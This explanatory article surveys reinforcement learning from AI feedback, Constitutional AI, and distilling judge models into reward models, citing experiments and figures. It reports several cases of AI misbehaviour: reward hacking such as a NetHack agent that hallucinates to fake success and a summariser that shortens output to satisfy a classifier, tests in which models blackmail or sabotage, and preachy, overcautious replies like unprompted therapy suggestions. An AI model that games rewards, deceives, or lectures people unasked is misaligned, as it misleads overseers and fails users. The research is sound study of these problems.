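After too much reinforcement learning, the policy's replies became preachy or full of stock reassurance. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, the over-trained policy's reply to a question about whether white people are superior to other races rejected the idea and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Similar phrases appeared in its replies to most hostile prompts, presumably because they scored well with the reward model.

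The samples the researchers chose to display contain a milder form of the same fault. When a user asked "Can you trust Asians?", the policy condemned the stereotype, urged the user to learn enough to become "an equal opportunity employer" and suggested therapy.

Besides changing the form of the labels, the researchers tried two remedies involving the principles. They reworded some to steer the judge away from such replies, and three of the 16 now include a warning, for example against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They also drew a new principle for each comparison instead of using one throughout, which made the reward model's scores more robust.

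Both remedies address a weakness that is greater in AI labels than in labels from a crowd of people. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* describes it as low noise and high bias. Individual workers disagree, and many of their errors cancel out, whereas a single judge with a single instruction makes the same error every time, and the policy learns it.

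### "Distil" in the founding paper

Bai and colleagues use the verb "distil" for both human and AI feedback. In one sentence, they write that "RLHF distills human preferences into a single preference model" (a reward model), and that in their own method "we distill LM [language model] interpretations of a set of principles" into the hybrid preference model. Elsewhere they write that the judge's harmlessness labels are "distilled back into a preference model".

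In this usage, distillation means compressing many judgements, from people or models, into a network that can score any reply. Hinton and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for training a student network to match a teacher network's probabilities. The AI half of the hybrid fits the narrower sense when the labels are soft, because the reward model is trained to match the judge's probabilities for (A) and (B). The human half does not, because a crowdworker supplies only a choice.

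The same researchers also mention "context distillation", a technique from Anthropic's earlier work that trains a model to behave as if it had been given a long prompt. They had dropped it because reinforcement learning brought a much larger improvement. They do not use the phrase "reward distillation" in their account.

### Two names for two things

In the abstract, "Constitutional AI" refers to both stages and "RLAIF" to the second. The model names are consistent with this, with SL-CAI for the model after supervised learning and RL-CAI for the model after reinforcement learning. In the closing discussion, though, Bai and colleagues use "Constitutional AI" only for critique and revision, and treat "RL with model-generated labels for harmlessness" as a separate method.

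Under either usage, Constitutional AI refers to the source of the standard, a written list of principles, while RLAIF refers to the source of the reward, a model's judgements. A developer can apply a constitution without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning a model on critiques and revisions, or use RLAIF without a constitution, by training on the verdicts of a judge instructed only to choose the better summary. Anthropic did both in its experiment, and some later writers have merged the terms. For example, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines RLAIF as feedback grounded in a human-written constitution.

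Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitution" because a short list of principles was enough to train a less harmful system, and because developers of a general AI system always choose some principles to govern it, even if they leave them unstated. The team had picked its own principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought a wider group of people should redo them.

### How principles enter Claude's training now

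Anthropic began training its Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023. That May, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* described using the principles as the 2022 experiment had, first for critique and revision and then for reinforcement learning on AI feedback.

By June 2024 Anthropic was using a similar procedure to train Claude's personality. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's account. Claude wrote messages relevant to a character trait, such as questions about its values, and produced several replies to each in keeping with the trait. It then ranked the replies by how well they fitted the trait, and Anthropic trained a reward model on the rankings. The data contained no human comparisons, although staff chose and adjusted the traits by hand.

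In January 2026 the company replaced the list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which explains at length why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. It argues that training on narrow rules can have broad side effects. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. Such a rule would produce replies like the 2022 policy's unprompted suggestion of therapy.

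The meaning of "constitution" has also shifted. Askell and colleagues compare their document to a person's constitution, meaning the person's basic nature and make-up, and say they do not intend it as a rigid legal code.

*Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post accompanying the constitution, is less specific about method than the 2022 account. Anthropic uses the constitution "at various stages of the training process", and Claude uses it to generate training data, including documents about the constitution, replies that fit its values and "rankings of possible responses". RLAIF relies on such rankings, but Anthropic gives no figures for them in the post and does not specify how reinforcement learning uses them. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the constitution's use in both supervised and reinforcement learning on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

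Anthropic still pays crowdworkers to help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. One remedy was to train models on conversations in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each reply, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit. Models trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved in about 1% of the tests, compared with 19% for models trained on the unrevised drafts. This method keeps the revision step from 2022 but replaces the one-line instruction with a passage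 of explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering a different set of training examples, modelled on the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15% when a language model with a written prompt did the filtering. They got worse results when they filtered by the scores of the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF. They believe this reward model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about how an AI should behave in such scenarios.

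## Does the method need a separate reward model?

A judge can replace the reward model. Researchers at Google tried this on summaries and helpful dialogue, and the policy did at least as well as one trained with a reward model. Their paper, *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), named both methods. In *canonical* RLAIF, the judge labels pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against the reward model, as at Anthropic. In *direct* RLAIF, the judge scores each response as the policy produces it.

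Lee and colleagues posted the first version of their paper online in September 2023, revised it twice, and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024. Most of their experiments use the canonical form and test whether AI labels can replace human labels.

### How the judge labels a pair

The judge was a general instruction-following version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been trained for the specific tasks. One task was summarising Reddit posts. The prompt contained instructions, a post and two summaries, and ended with "Preferred Summary=". The researchers turned PaLM 2's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token into a soft label, as Anthropic had done with (A) and (B).

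The order of the summaries affected the answer. When the researchers swapped the two and asked again, the smallest PaLM 2 model, XS, chose the same position both times in 56% of cases, which means it picked a different summary the second time. When the largest model, L, chose the same position twice, it was nearly always the first. For the two smaller models, it was nearly always the second.

Lee and colleagues therefore asked the judge about every pair of summaries in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second, the label for A is 0.65. A judge that always gave 90% to the second position, whatever the text, would produce 0.1 and 0.9 for A, which average to 0.5. The reward model would then learn that the two summaries are equally good, which is uninformative but better than learning a preference based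 on their order.

They could also have the judge reason first, as Anthropic had, by asking it to explain which summary was better and adding the explanation to the prompt before asking for its verdict.

To choose among these options, they measured how often the judge's favourite matched the one people had picked. Larger judges matched people more often and depended less on the order:

| Judge | Matched the human choice | Chose the same position after the swap |
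|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

The wording of the prompt mattered less than the size of the judge model. When asked only which summary was better, PaLM 2 L agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and detailed instructions plus reasoning added only 1.9 points. Worked examples lowered agreement, from 77.4% with none to 69.8% with eight. Sampling 16 explanations and combining the verdicts also lowered it, to 72.8%, whereas Anthropic had seen a small gain from averaging over five.

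Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an estimate that human annotators agree with one another on 73–77% of these pairs. The comparison probably favors the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the human annotator was confident.

### AI labels against human labels

For the main experiment, the researchers had PaLM 2 L relabel pairs from existing datasets of human comparisons. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. All policies and reward models were PaLM 2 XS, and the reinforcement learning algorithm was a version of REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO. The baseline was the policy before any reinforcement learning.

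For each item, three human raters then ranked the responses from the different policies. For harmlessness, they instead marked each response as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank.

Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging about 164 and 161 characters against 132. Raters often prefer longer summaries, so Lee and colleagues also estimated how often each policy would have won if the two responses had been equally long. The table gives those estimates in brackets.

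| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-label policy preferred to the baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-label policy preferred to the baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-label policy preferred to the human-label policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in this table was statistically significant. The AI-label policy did better on harmless dialogue, where raters judged 88% of its responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the baseline. Response length did not explain the gap.

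The researchers also used an AI judge to choose the final version of every policy, including those trained on human labels. For each policy, they shortlisted four saved copies that earned high rewards, used a language model to judge how often each beat the baseline, and read a dozen examples themselves.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a weak guide to the quality of a policy trained against it. On human comparisons that neither had seen, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on AI labels in all three tasks, including summaries (79.3% to 74.2%) and helpful dialogue (76.0% to 67.8%), but it did not produce a better policy. Among the AI-labelled reward models for summaries, the one trained on labels from the bare question was more accurate (77.9%) than the one trained on labels from detailed instructions and reasoning (74.2%), but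 it produced the worse policy.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Adding AI labels to the human labels did not help. The policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, PaLM 2 XS, which was the same size as the policy. The trained policy still beat the baseline 68% of the time, and the drop from 71% was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). So a judge that agreed with people on fewer than two in three pairs of summaries was still good enough to improve the policy. They do not call this result strict self-improvement, because the judge and the starting policy had been fine-tuned differently and the judge compared summaries from other models.

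### One response, one score

Direct RLAIF changes what the researchers ask the judge. For summaries, the prompt told PaLM 2 that it was an expert rater and should give a score from 1 to 10, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY". The researchers did not simply take the number it would have written. They computed the probability of each of the ten possible scores, rescaled these to add up to one, and took the average score weighted by probability:

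$$s(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8. The expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescale scores to lie between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, with 1 becoming −1 and 10 becoming 1, the reward is about 0.36.

Averaging lets the reward reflect small differences. If the judge had put 0.3 on 6 and 0.2 on 8, its most likely answer would still have been 7, but the expected score would have been 6.9.

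Small differences in score matter because the penalty for diverging from the reference model was light. Lee and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.95 and the KL penalty by 0.05, which is equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.053 in the standard objective. With that value, if one response scores a full point higher than another on the ten-point scale, the optimal policy raises its relative odds by a factor of about 68. A tenth of a point raises them by a factor of about 1.5, and a difference that small could easily be noise in the judge's probabilities.

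The researchers used PaLM 2 XS to judge the summaries because running a large model on every sample would have taken a lot of compute. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 74% of the time, and to the policy trained by canonical RLAIF with the same small judge 60% of the time. Correcting for length lowers these figures to 65% and 56%.

Their conference slides, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), also report that in helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time and canonical RLAIF beat it 63% of the time. A gap of that size was not significant on the summaries, so it is weak evidence that direct RLAIF is better at dialogue.

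The 60% figure is the best evidence that removing the reward model helps, because both methods used the same judge, PaLM 2 XS. But the judge chose between two summaries when there was a reward model and rated a single summary when there wasn't. PaLM 2 XS often chose between summaries based on their position, which can't happen when it rates only one. Some of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding a task that PaLM 2 XS did badly. The gain might be smaller with a larger judge that is better at comparing pairs.

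Later work is also less favourable to plain scoring. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites Gunjal and colleagues for the finding that a judge's 1–10 score, given without a reference answer, performs poorly as a reward signal. That work concerns reasoning problems, which may account for the difference. A judge can assess a summary by comparing it with the post, but it has little basis for scoring a maths answer if it cannot solve the problem.

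### What the reward model saves

The usual argument for a reward model is that it saves compute, since without one the judge has to run on every sample. Lee and colleagues had 123,000 Reddit posts, held back about 5%, and ran reinforcement learning over the rest eight times. With one summary per post on each pass, a judge used directly would have to score about 930,000 summaries. In the canonical setup, which trains a reward model, the judge had to label 92,000 pairs in both orders, or 184,000 verdicts. Far fewer would have been enough, because a reward model trained on 5,000 AI-labelled pairs was almost as accurate as one trained on all of them.

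Given these numbers, a developer with a fixed budget can use a large judge to train a reward model or a small judge to reward the policy directly. Lee and colleagues note that the direct method costs more whenever the judge is larger than the reward model. They did not report a direct run with PaLM 2 L on the summarization task, so their experiments do not show which option is the better use of the budget.

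### The stale reward model

In the 2024 version, Lee and colleagues give a further reason for scoring directly. A reward model can become "stale" as the policy trains, because it is trained on a fixed set of responses while reinforcement learning gradually changes the policy's responses. As these become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, its scores become less reliable.

Such a drift can happen as training changes the summaries. By the end, both policies were writing summaries nearly a quarter longer than the baseline's. The labelled pairs also came from models that OpenAI had trained for an earlier study, so the reward models were not trained on any summaries by the policies they were scoring. The Pong agent of 2017 that played endless volleys is an extreme case of the same problem.

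One remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly collected new human comparisons of the current policy's summaries of Reddit posts and retrained the reward model on them. An AI judge would make the new labels cheap, but the developers would still have to generate responses, label them and retrain the reward model each time.

Direct RLAIF avoids this work because the judge has not been fitted to a small set of responses for the task. In canonical RLAIF, errors arise both because the judge differs from human opinion and because the reward model copies the judge imperfectly. Direct RLAIF removes only the second source of error, so a policy can still find responses that the judge overrates.

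Lee and colleagues' 60% does not show that staleness caused the difference. Showing that would have required a third policy, trained against a reward model that was refreshed along the way. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta, 2026) came closer to testing the idea. Its rewards came from language models that reason before comparing several responses. The team trained some of these judges *on-policy*, on responses from the policy being trained, and others on responses from elsewhere. The on-policy judges gave better results than the others, and also beat judges that were only prompted, including a larger one with about 120 billion parameters.

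This supports the view that staleness is the problem but points to a different fix. Aggarwal and colleagues kept training the judge and changed what it trained on, whereas Lee and colleagues stopped training a scorer altogether. Aggarwal and colleagues' judges also wrote out their reasoning, and they think ordinary reward models are easier to exploit because they cannot do this. Training can help very small judges too. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got a better policy from a trained judge of 1.7 billion parameters than from a prompted one of 8 billion.

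### Three versions of one paper

Writers often cite Lee and colleagues with the year 2023 for both forms of RLAIF, but the text changed a good deal between versions.

The September 2023 version covers only summarisation. It treats training a reward model on AI labels as a kind of model distillation. It has no experiment on direct RLAIF, but lists "how well using a LLM to directly assign rewards performs" among the questions for future work.

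The experiment first appeared in the December 2023 version, together with the two dialogue tasks. This version also calls the canonical setup "distilled RLAIF" because, in the abstract's words, "LLM preference labels are first distilled into a reward model", which is then used to train the policy. In the other method, "direct RLAIF", the researchers prompt the LLM judge for reward scores instead.

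By September 2024 the title had become *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, and the methods were called "canonical RLAIF" and "d-RLAIF". The "d" stands for "direct", but a reader of the December text could just as well take it for "distilled", the name of the opposite method. This version also presents d-RLAIF as a technique the paper introduces and includes the argument about stale reward models.

The direct form was first called that in December 2023. "Canonical" referred from the start to the pipeline in *Constitutional AI*, which Lee and colleagues credit with introducing RLAIF. They use "distilled" only for the step from judge to reward model, not for training the policy.

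### Had Anthropic already compared human and AI feedback?

Lee and colleagues present their comparison as new. They write that Bai and colleagues "did not directly compare the efficacy of human vs. AI feedback", and so left open whether RLAIF could replace RLHF.

Bai and colleagues compared policies trained on AI labels and on human labels, giving all of them the same training prompts to keep the test controlled. They list among their contributions a policy "equaling or exceeding" what they got from human feedback on harmlessness.

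The AI-label and human-label policies differed in more than their labels. The human labels were collected before the instructions changed. The AI-label policy also started from the model fine-tuned on critiques and revisions, which was already fairly harmless, while the human-label policy started from a pretrained model without that fine-tuning. An advantage for the AI-label policy could therefore come from the supervised stage, the change of instructions or the AI labels, and the ratings cannot separate these effects.

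Lee and colleagues' denial is historically too strong, then, but it is fair if "directly" means changing only who supplies the labels. Their own summarisation experiment comes close to that standard. Both reward models learned from the same pairs, and both policies started from the same model. The one difference they report is in where the reward models started. The one for AI labels started from the summarisation baseline and the one for human labels from plain PaLM 2 XS, because each was more accurate that way.

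Their dialogue experiments share part of Anthropic's problem, because the human and AI labels may follow different ideas of a good reply. The human labels come from Anthropic's 2022 study, which produced the evasive assistant, while PaLM 2 followed instructions written at Google. Evasiveness probably does not explain the 12-point gap in harmlessness, since raters judging a response on its own would presumably mark a refusal as harmless. Still, the tie on summaries is firmer evidence about AI labels in general than the win on harmlessness.

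### Who first took the reward straight from a language model?

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also has a claim to have introduced direct RLAIF. It came out in February 2023, ten months before Lee and colleagues added the direct form. Kwon, Xie and colleagues wrote that they "introduce the idea of using LLMs as a proxy reward function", that is, as a substitute for a reward that someone would otherwise have to program or learn from data. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference, which took submissions in September 2022, and Lee and colleagues cite it as a 2022 paper, so the idea may be slightly older than *Constitutional AI*.

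Kwon and colleagues wanted people to be able to describe the behaviour they were after in ordinary language. Their example is a salary negotiation, in which one person might want a stubborn agent and another a versatile one. Neither would know how to write "versatile" as a formula. Their method works as follows:

1. The user describes the goal, or gives a few examples of behaviour with the verdicts "yes" or "no" and short explanations.
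2. The agent plays through a round of the task, and a program turns what happened into text.
3. GPT-3 receives a description of the task, the user's goal, the text of the round and a question asking whether the agent met the goal.
4. Another program converts the answer into a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent trains on it.

They used no reward model and did not fine-tune GPT-3, and they contrast their method with RLHF on exactly this point.

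They tested it on three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The agent had to learn which offers a particular user would refuse, such as any below 30%. In a set of two-player games, it had to reach outcomes that were fair or efficient by a named standard. In the negotiation task DealOrNoDeal, it had to bargain over books, hats and balls in a given style. The figures below are averages over several goals in each task.

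| Task | GPT-3's rewards that were correct | Agent's success | Agent's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 61% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 90% | 80% | 84% |

The agents in the two-player games scored much higher than the GPT-3 rewards they learned from. GPT-3 got credit only if it named no wrong outcome, while an agent needed to find just one right outcome. This resembles Lee and colleagues' result, in which the policy still learned something useful from a small judge that was often wrong.

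In the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3 did well when the prompt included one example with an explanation, but its accuracy fell by about 32 points on average without the explanation. Ten volunteers also chose their own negotiating styles and rated how well agents matched them. Agents trained on the volunteers' examples averaged 3.7 out of 5, and agents trained on the reversed verdicts averaged 1.6.

These experiments differ from direct RLAIF in two ways. They trained agents to play games and negotiate, not to be general assistants. And GPT-3 judged new behaviour during training only in the negotiations, because for the two simpler tasks the researchers collected its answers in batches beforehand and stored them. Kwon and colleagues also list the yes-or-no reward as a limitation, and planned to use the probabilities of GPT-3's words to get a finer one. Lee and colleagues' expected score uses word probabilities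 in this way.

A second forerunner, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), also came mostly from Google and worked on the same kind of task as Lee and colleagues. It trained a summariser to stop inventing facts, but its judge was an existing classifier of 11 billion parameters that had learned to decide whether one text follows from another. The reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the summary followed from the article, so a summary rated 90% likely to be supported earned about −0.1, and one rated 10% likely earned −2.3. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the original summariser.

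On a set of BBC news articles, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 64% to 95%. Human raters found only 57% of the new summaries fully supported by the article, up from 27%. They also judged the new summaries more concise and better at capturing the important points, although the reward measured neither quality.

Much of the gap between 95% and 57% came from details that the classifier missed. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article did not mention it. Roit and colleagues point out that the policy cannot learn to avoid an error that the classifier cannot detect. When they repeated the training with a small policy of 220 million parameters, it satisfied the classifier in a different way, by writing summaries about half as long as the reference ones, which left less room for errors.

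By mid-2023, Roit and colleagues had applied most of the components of direct RLAIF to a language model, including the use of a probability as a reward. Their project shared an author, Johan Ferret, with that of Lee and colleagues, and several of Roit's other co-authors helped build the reinforcement learning software that Lee's team used. But Roit's classifier could assess only one quality, like DeepMind's 2022 detector of offensive replies.

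*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a survey, names Kwon and colleagues as the first to use a large language model to design an agent's rewards. That is fair if it means a general model following written instructions, and Lee and colleagues never disputed it. Their September 2023 version listed both Kwon's and Roit's papers among the work that inspired them. In December they added a method that applies a prompted judge to a language model's own writing and turns the judge's probabilities into a graded score, and they had people compare its results with those of the canonical method.

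## How is a judge model distilled into a reward model?

Direct RLAIF runs a judge on every response the policy writes. When the best available judge is too expensive for that, developers keep the reward model and train it to copy the judge. This is called *judge-to-reward-model distillation*. The judge is the teacher, and the reward model, which returns a single number, is the student. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this distillation as standard practice.

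### Four stages

Developers follow the same stages as in canonical RLAIF. They collect responses, get the judge's verdicts on them, train the student reward model on those verdicts, and then train the policy on the student's rewards. For example, Zhou and colleagues collected responses from several models of different families and sizes so that the responses would vary in style and quality. The verdicts may be a winner for each pair of responses, a probability, a score or a grade.

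The main reason to distill a judge is cost. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, estimate that GPT-4's verdicts on one set of 20,000 pairs cost $364, or just under two cents each. Once the judge has labelled the pairs, this cost doesn't grow with the number of responses the policy writes. A reward model is also faster, because it needs only a single pass through the text, while a judge that reasons in words produces its answer token by token.

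A reward model can also give a finer signal than the judge. If a judge sorts responses into three grades, every response in a grade earns the same reward, and the policy cannot learn which of two average responses is better. A reward model trained on those grades gives each response its own score. It infers the extra detail from how closely a response resembles those in the higher grades, and the inference can be wrong. Judges that answer in one token don't need a reward model for this, since Lee and colleagues got a fractional score directly from the judge's probabilities.

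### Where the name came from

*A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the heading "Distilled Reward Model Training" for fitting a reward model to a teacher's feedback. It treats reinforcement learning as one way to distil a teacher into a policy. A reward model first learns the teacher's preferences, and the policy then trains against it under the usual KL penalty. Both the reward model and the policy count as students.

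The survey by Xu and colleagues uses the Bradley–Terry loss with a plain winner and loser, which discards how strongly the teacher preferred the winner. Their examples include Bai and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They add that using the teacher directly as the reward may work better, but takes more compute than "a smaller distilled reward model".

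The survey's heading followed a usage that began with Bai and colleagues and that Lee and colleagues had also adopted. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues likewise wrote in *Motif* (October 2023) that they "distill the preferences" of a language model into a reward function.

Random network distillation, an older method that Klissarov and colleagues used as a baseline, also derives a reward from distillation, but in a different sense. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialised one, and rewards an agent for reaching situations where the copy is poor, since these are unfamiliar. The reward measures novelty and involves no judgement of quality.

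### A reward for a dungeon game

Klissarov and colleagues applied the four stages to NetHack, a game in which the player explores randomly generated dungeon levels, collects objects and fights monsters. An agent trained from scratch has to learn by trial and error that a key opens a door. A language model has picked up such facts from its training text, but it would struggle to control the game move by move, so the researchers used it only to judge events.

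NetHack displays a short message on 10–20% of its screens, for example when the player kills a monster or bumps into a wall. The researchers recorded about 10,000 games by agents at different stages of training, then showed pairs of messages from these games to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They prompted the model to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse the two messages, and choose the first, the second or neither.

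The student was a small network that read one message, character by character, and returned a score. It learned through the Bradley–Terry loss, with the label split evenly when Llama 2 chose neither. The researchers then adjusted the student's score $r$ before giving it to the agent:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} r / N^{\beta} & \text{if } r \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

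The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low scores, which reduces the noise from Llama 2's mistakes. $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and the division stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a message worth 2 points would earn only 1 on its fourth appearance.

Distillation was almost unavoidable here because Llama 2 would otherwise have had to judge 100 to 200 million messages in a training run of a billion steps. Each agent that supplied the recorded games had trained for that many steps.

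An agent trained only on the distilled reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score hurried down to levels where the monsters were too strong for it, while the agent trained on the distilled reward fought more, gained experience and lived longer. The researchers could also change how the agent played by changing the prompt they gave Llama 2.

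The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. An agent trained on the distilled reward plus the game's reward for the task succeeded about 30% of the time. But it had learned to eat a monster corpse that causes hallucinations, then wait until another creature looked like the oracle, which the game counted as success. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because the distilled reward led to sensible play by itself and the fault appeared only when the two rewards were combined.

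### From grades to numbers

The shopping site Taobao uses language models to write short explanations of why it recommends a product. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the judge for these texts. Separate evaluators check qualities such as clarity, factual accuracy and attractiveness, and a reviewer combines their findings into a grade of Superior, Average or Bad. A single serious defect makes a text Bad. The RecGPT team did not use this judge directly as the reward because its three grades were too coarse and its multi-step evaluation was too slow.

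The "Judge-as-a-Reward" method starts the student as a copy of the judge, a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, and replaces its word-predicting layer with one that outputs a number from 0 to 1. The student therefore starts with what the judge learned and is presumably just as large. Distillation here saves computation by skipping the written evaluation, not by making the model smaller.

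The training loss compares each response with all those of a lower grade in its group:

$$L = -\sum_{y} \log \frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)} + \sum_{y' \text{ graded lower}} e^{f(y')}}$$

Here $f(y)$ is the student's score, and the outer sum covers the Superior and Average responses. With a single lower-graded response, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. Scores stay between 0 and 1, so two responses can differ by at most 1 point, which gives a preference of at most 73%. This limits the student's confidence much as Anthropic's clamped labels did, although the RecGPT team chose the range to keep training stable.

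Human annotators rated 40.7% of the resulting policy's explanations as high quality, compared with 37.6% when the student had learned to grade each response separately and 36.0% for the site's previous system, which also differed in other ways. The judge agreed with people about which explanations were Superior only 70% of the time, even though its training data included human labels.

Zhou and colleagues took the size of the difference from the teacher. They asked it to score both responses and trained the student to reproduce the gap:

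$$L = \Big(\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - \big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\Big)^2$$

In this formula, $r$ is the student's score, $s$ the teacher's, $y_w$ the better response and $y_l$ the worse one. If the teacher gives the two responses 8 and 6, the loss is zero when the student's scores are 2 apart, and 1 when they are 1 or 3 apart. A soft label would instead set the gap from the teacher's probability. To keep the scores consistent, the researchers showed the teacher the score it had given the worse response and asked it to score the better one on the same scale.

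### Labels without a verdict from a language model

The student needs labels, but they don't have to come from asking a language model which response is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, argue that language models are trained to generate text and judge it unreliably. They worked with maths and multiple-choice questions, and used the teacher's own answers as the source of labels:

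1. The teacher answers each question several times, with little randomness.
2. If one final answer makes up more than 70% of the attempts, the researchers treat it as correct. Otherwise they mark the question as one the teacher cannot solve.
3. The policy, already fine-tuned on the teacher's good answers, writes its own responses. A response counts as correct if its final answer matches the teacher's.
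4. The reward model, which starts as a copy of the policy, learns to tell correct from incorrect responses. It also learns to rank the teacher's correct responses above the policy's correct ones, and those above the policy's incorrect ones.

The teacher never evaluates a response, so "distilling rewards" is a looser description here than in RLAIF. Ranking the teacher's responses above the policy's assumes that the teacher's reasoning is sounder, since a weaker model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. This ranking might also teach the reward model to recognise the teacher's style.

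In reinforcement learning, a response with no identifiable final answer received −5, and a response that contradicted the teacher's answer could earn at most zero. For questions the teacher could not solve, there was no answer to check against, so the reward came from the reward model alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained policy could outperform its teacher. But if the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, the vote will label that answer correct.

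Huang and colleagues replaced the judge with short computer programs. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten rubrics and had it write 80 Python functions that score responses by measurable features. One checks logical coherence partly by measuring how much the vocabulary changes from passage to passage. The researchers kept the functions that did best on 500 test pairs. For each new pair, each remaining function votes for one response, or abstains if its two scores are close, and a statistical model weights the votes by each function's estimated accuracy.

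They then trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on 20,000 pairs, once with GPT-4's labels and once with the programs' labels, and repeated this on a second dataset.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Cost of labels | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $364 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
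| JudgeLM | Programs | $6 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The reward models trained on GPT-4's labels did better on the datasets they came from, where GPT-4 probably also supplied the labels used for testing. Those trained on the programs' labels did better on RewardBench, a separate test made of pairs with a known better response. All four RewardBench results are weak, since guessing would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues got 70.3% from the same small model with only 10,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The programs are clearly cheaper, but these results do not establish that their labels produce good reward models.

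### A small probe against a larger judge

The 1.7-billion-parameter judge with which Xie and colleagues outdid a prompted one of 8 billion was itself distilled, and its labels came from GPT-4o.

Each question has a rubric, with a weight for each criterion. The small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the question, a response and one criterion, but does not write an answer. A simple classifier, called a *probe*, reads the model's internal activations at the last token and returns the probability that the response meets the criterion. The reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. If a criterion with weight 3 gets 0.9 and one with weight 1 gets 0.5, the reward is 0.8.

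Only the probe is trained. Its 3,766 yes-or-no labels came from GPT-4o marking 500 responses against their rubrics, which cost about $2.43. The method relies on the small model encoding more information than it can express. On a fixed set of science answers, the probe scored 0.835 for agreement with GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.443 for Qwen3-1.7B's own written verdicts.

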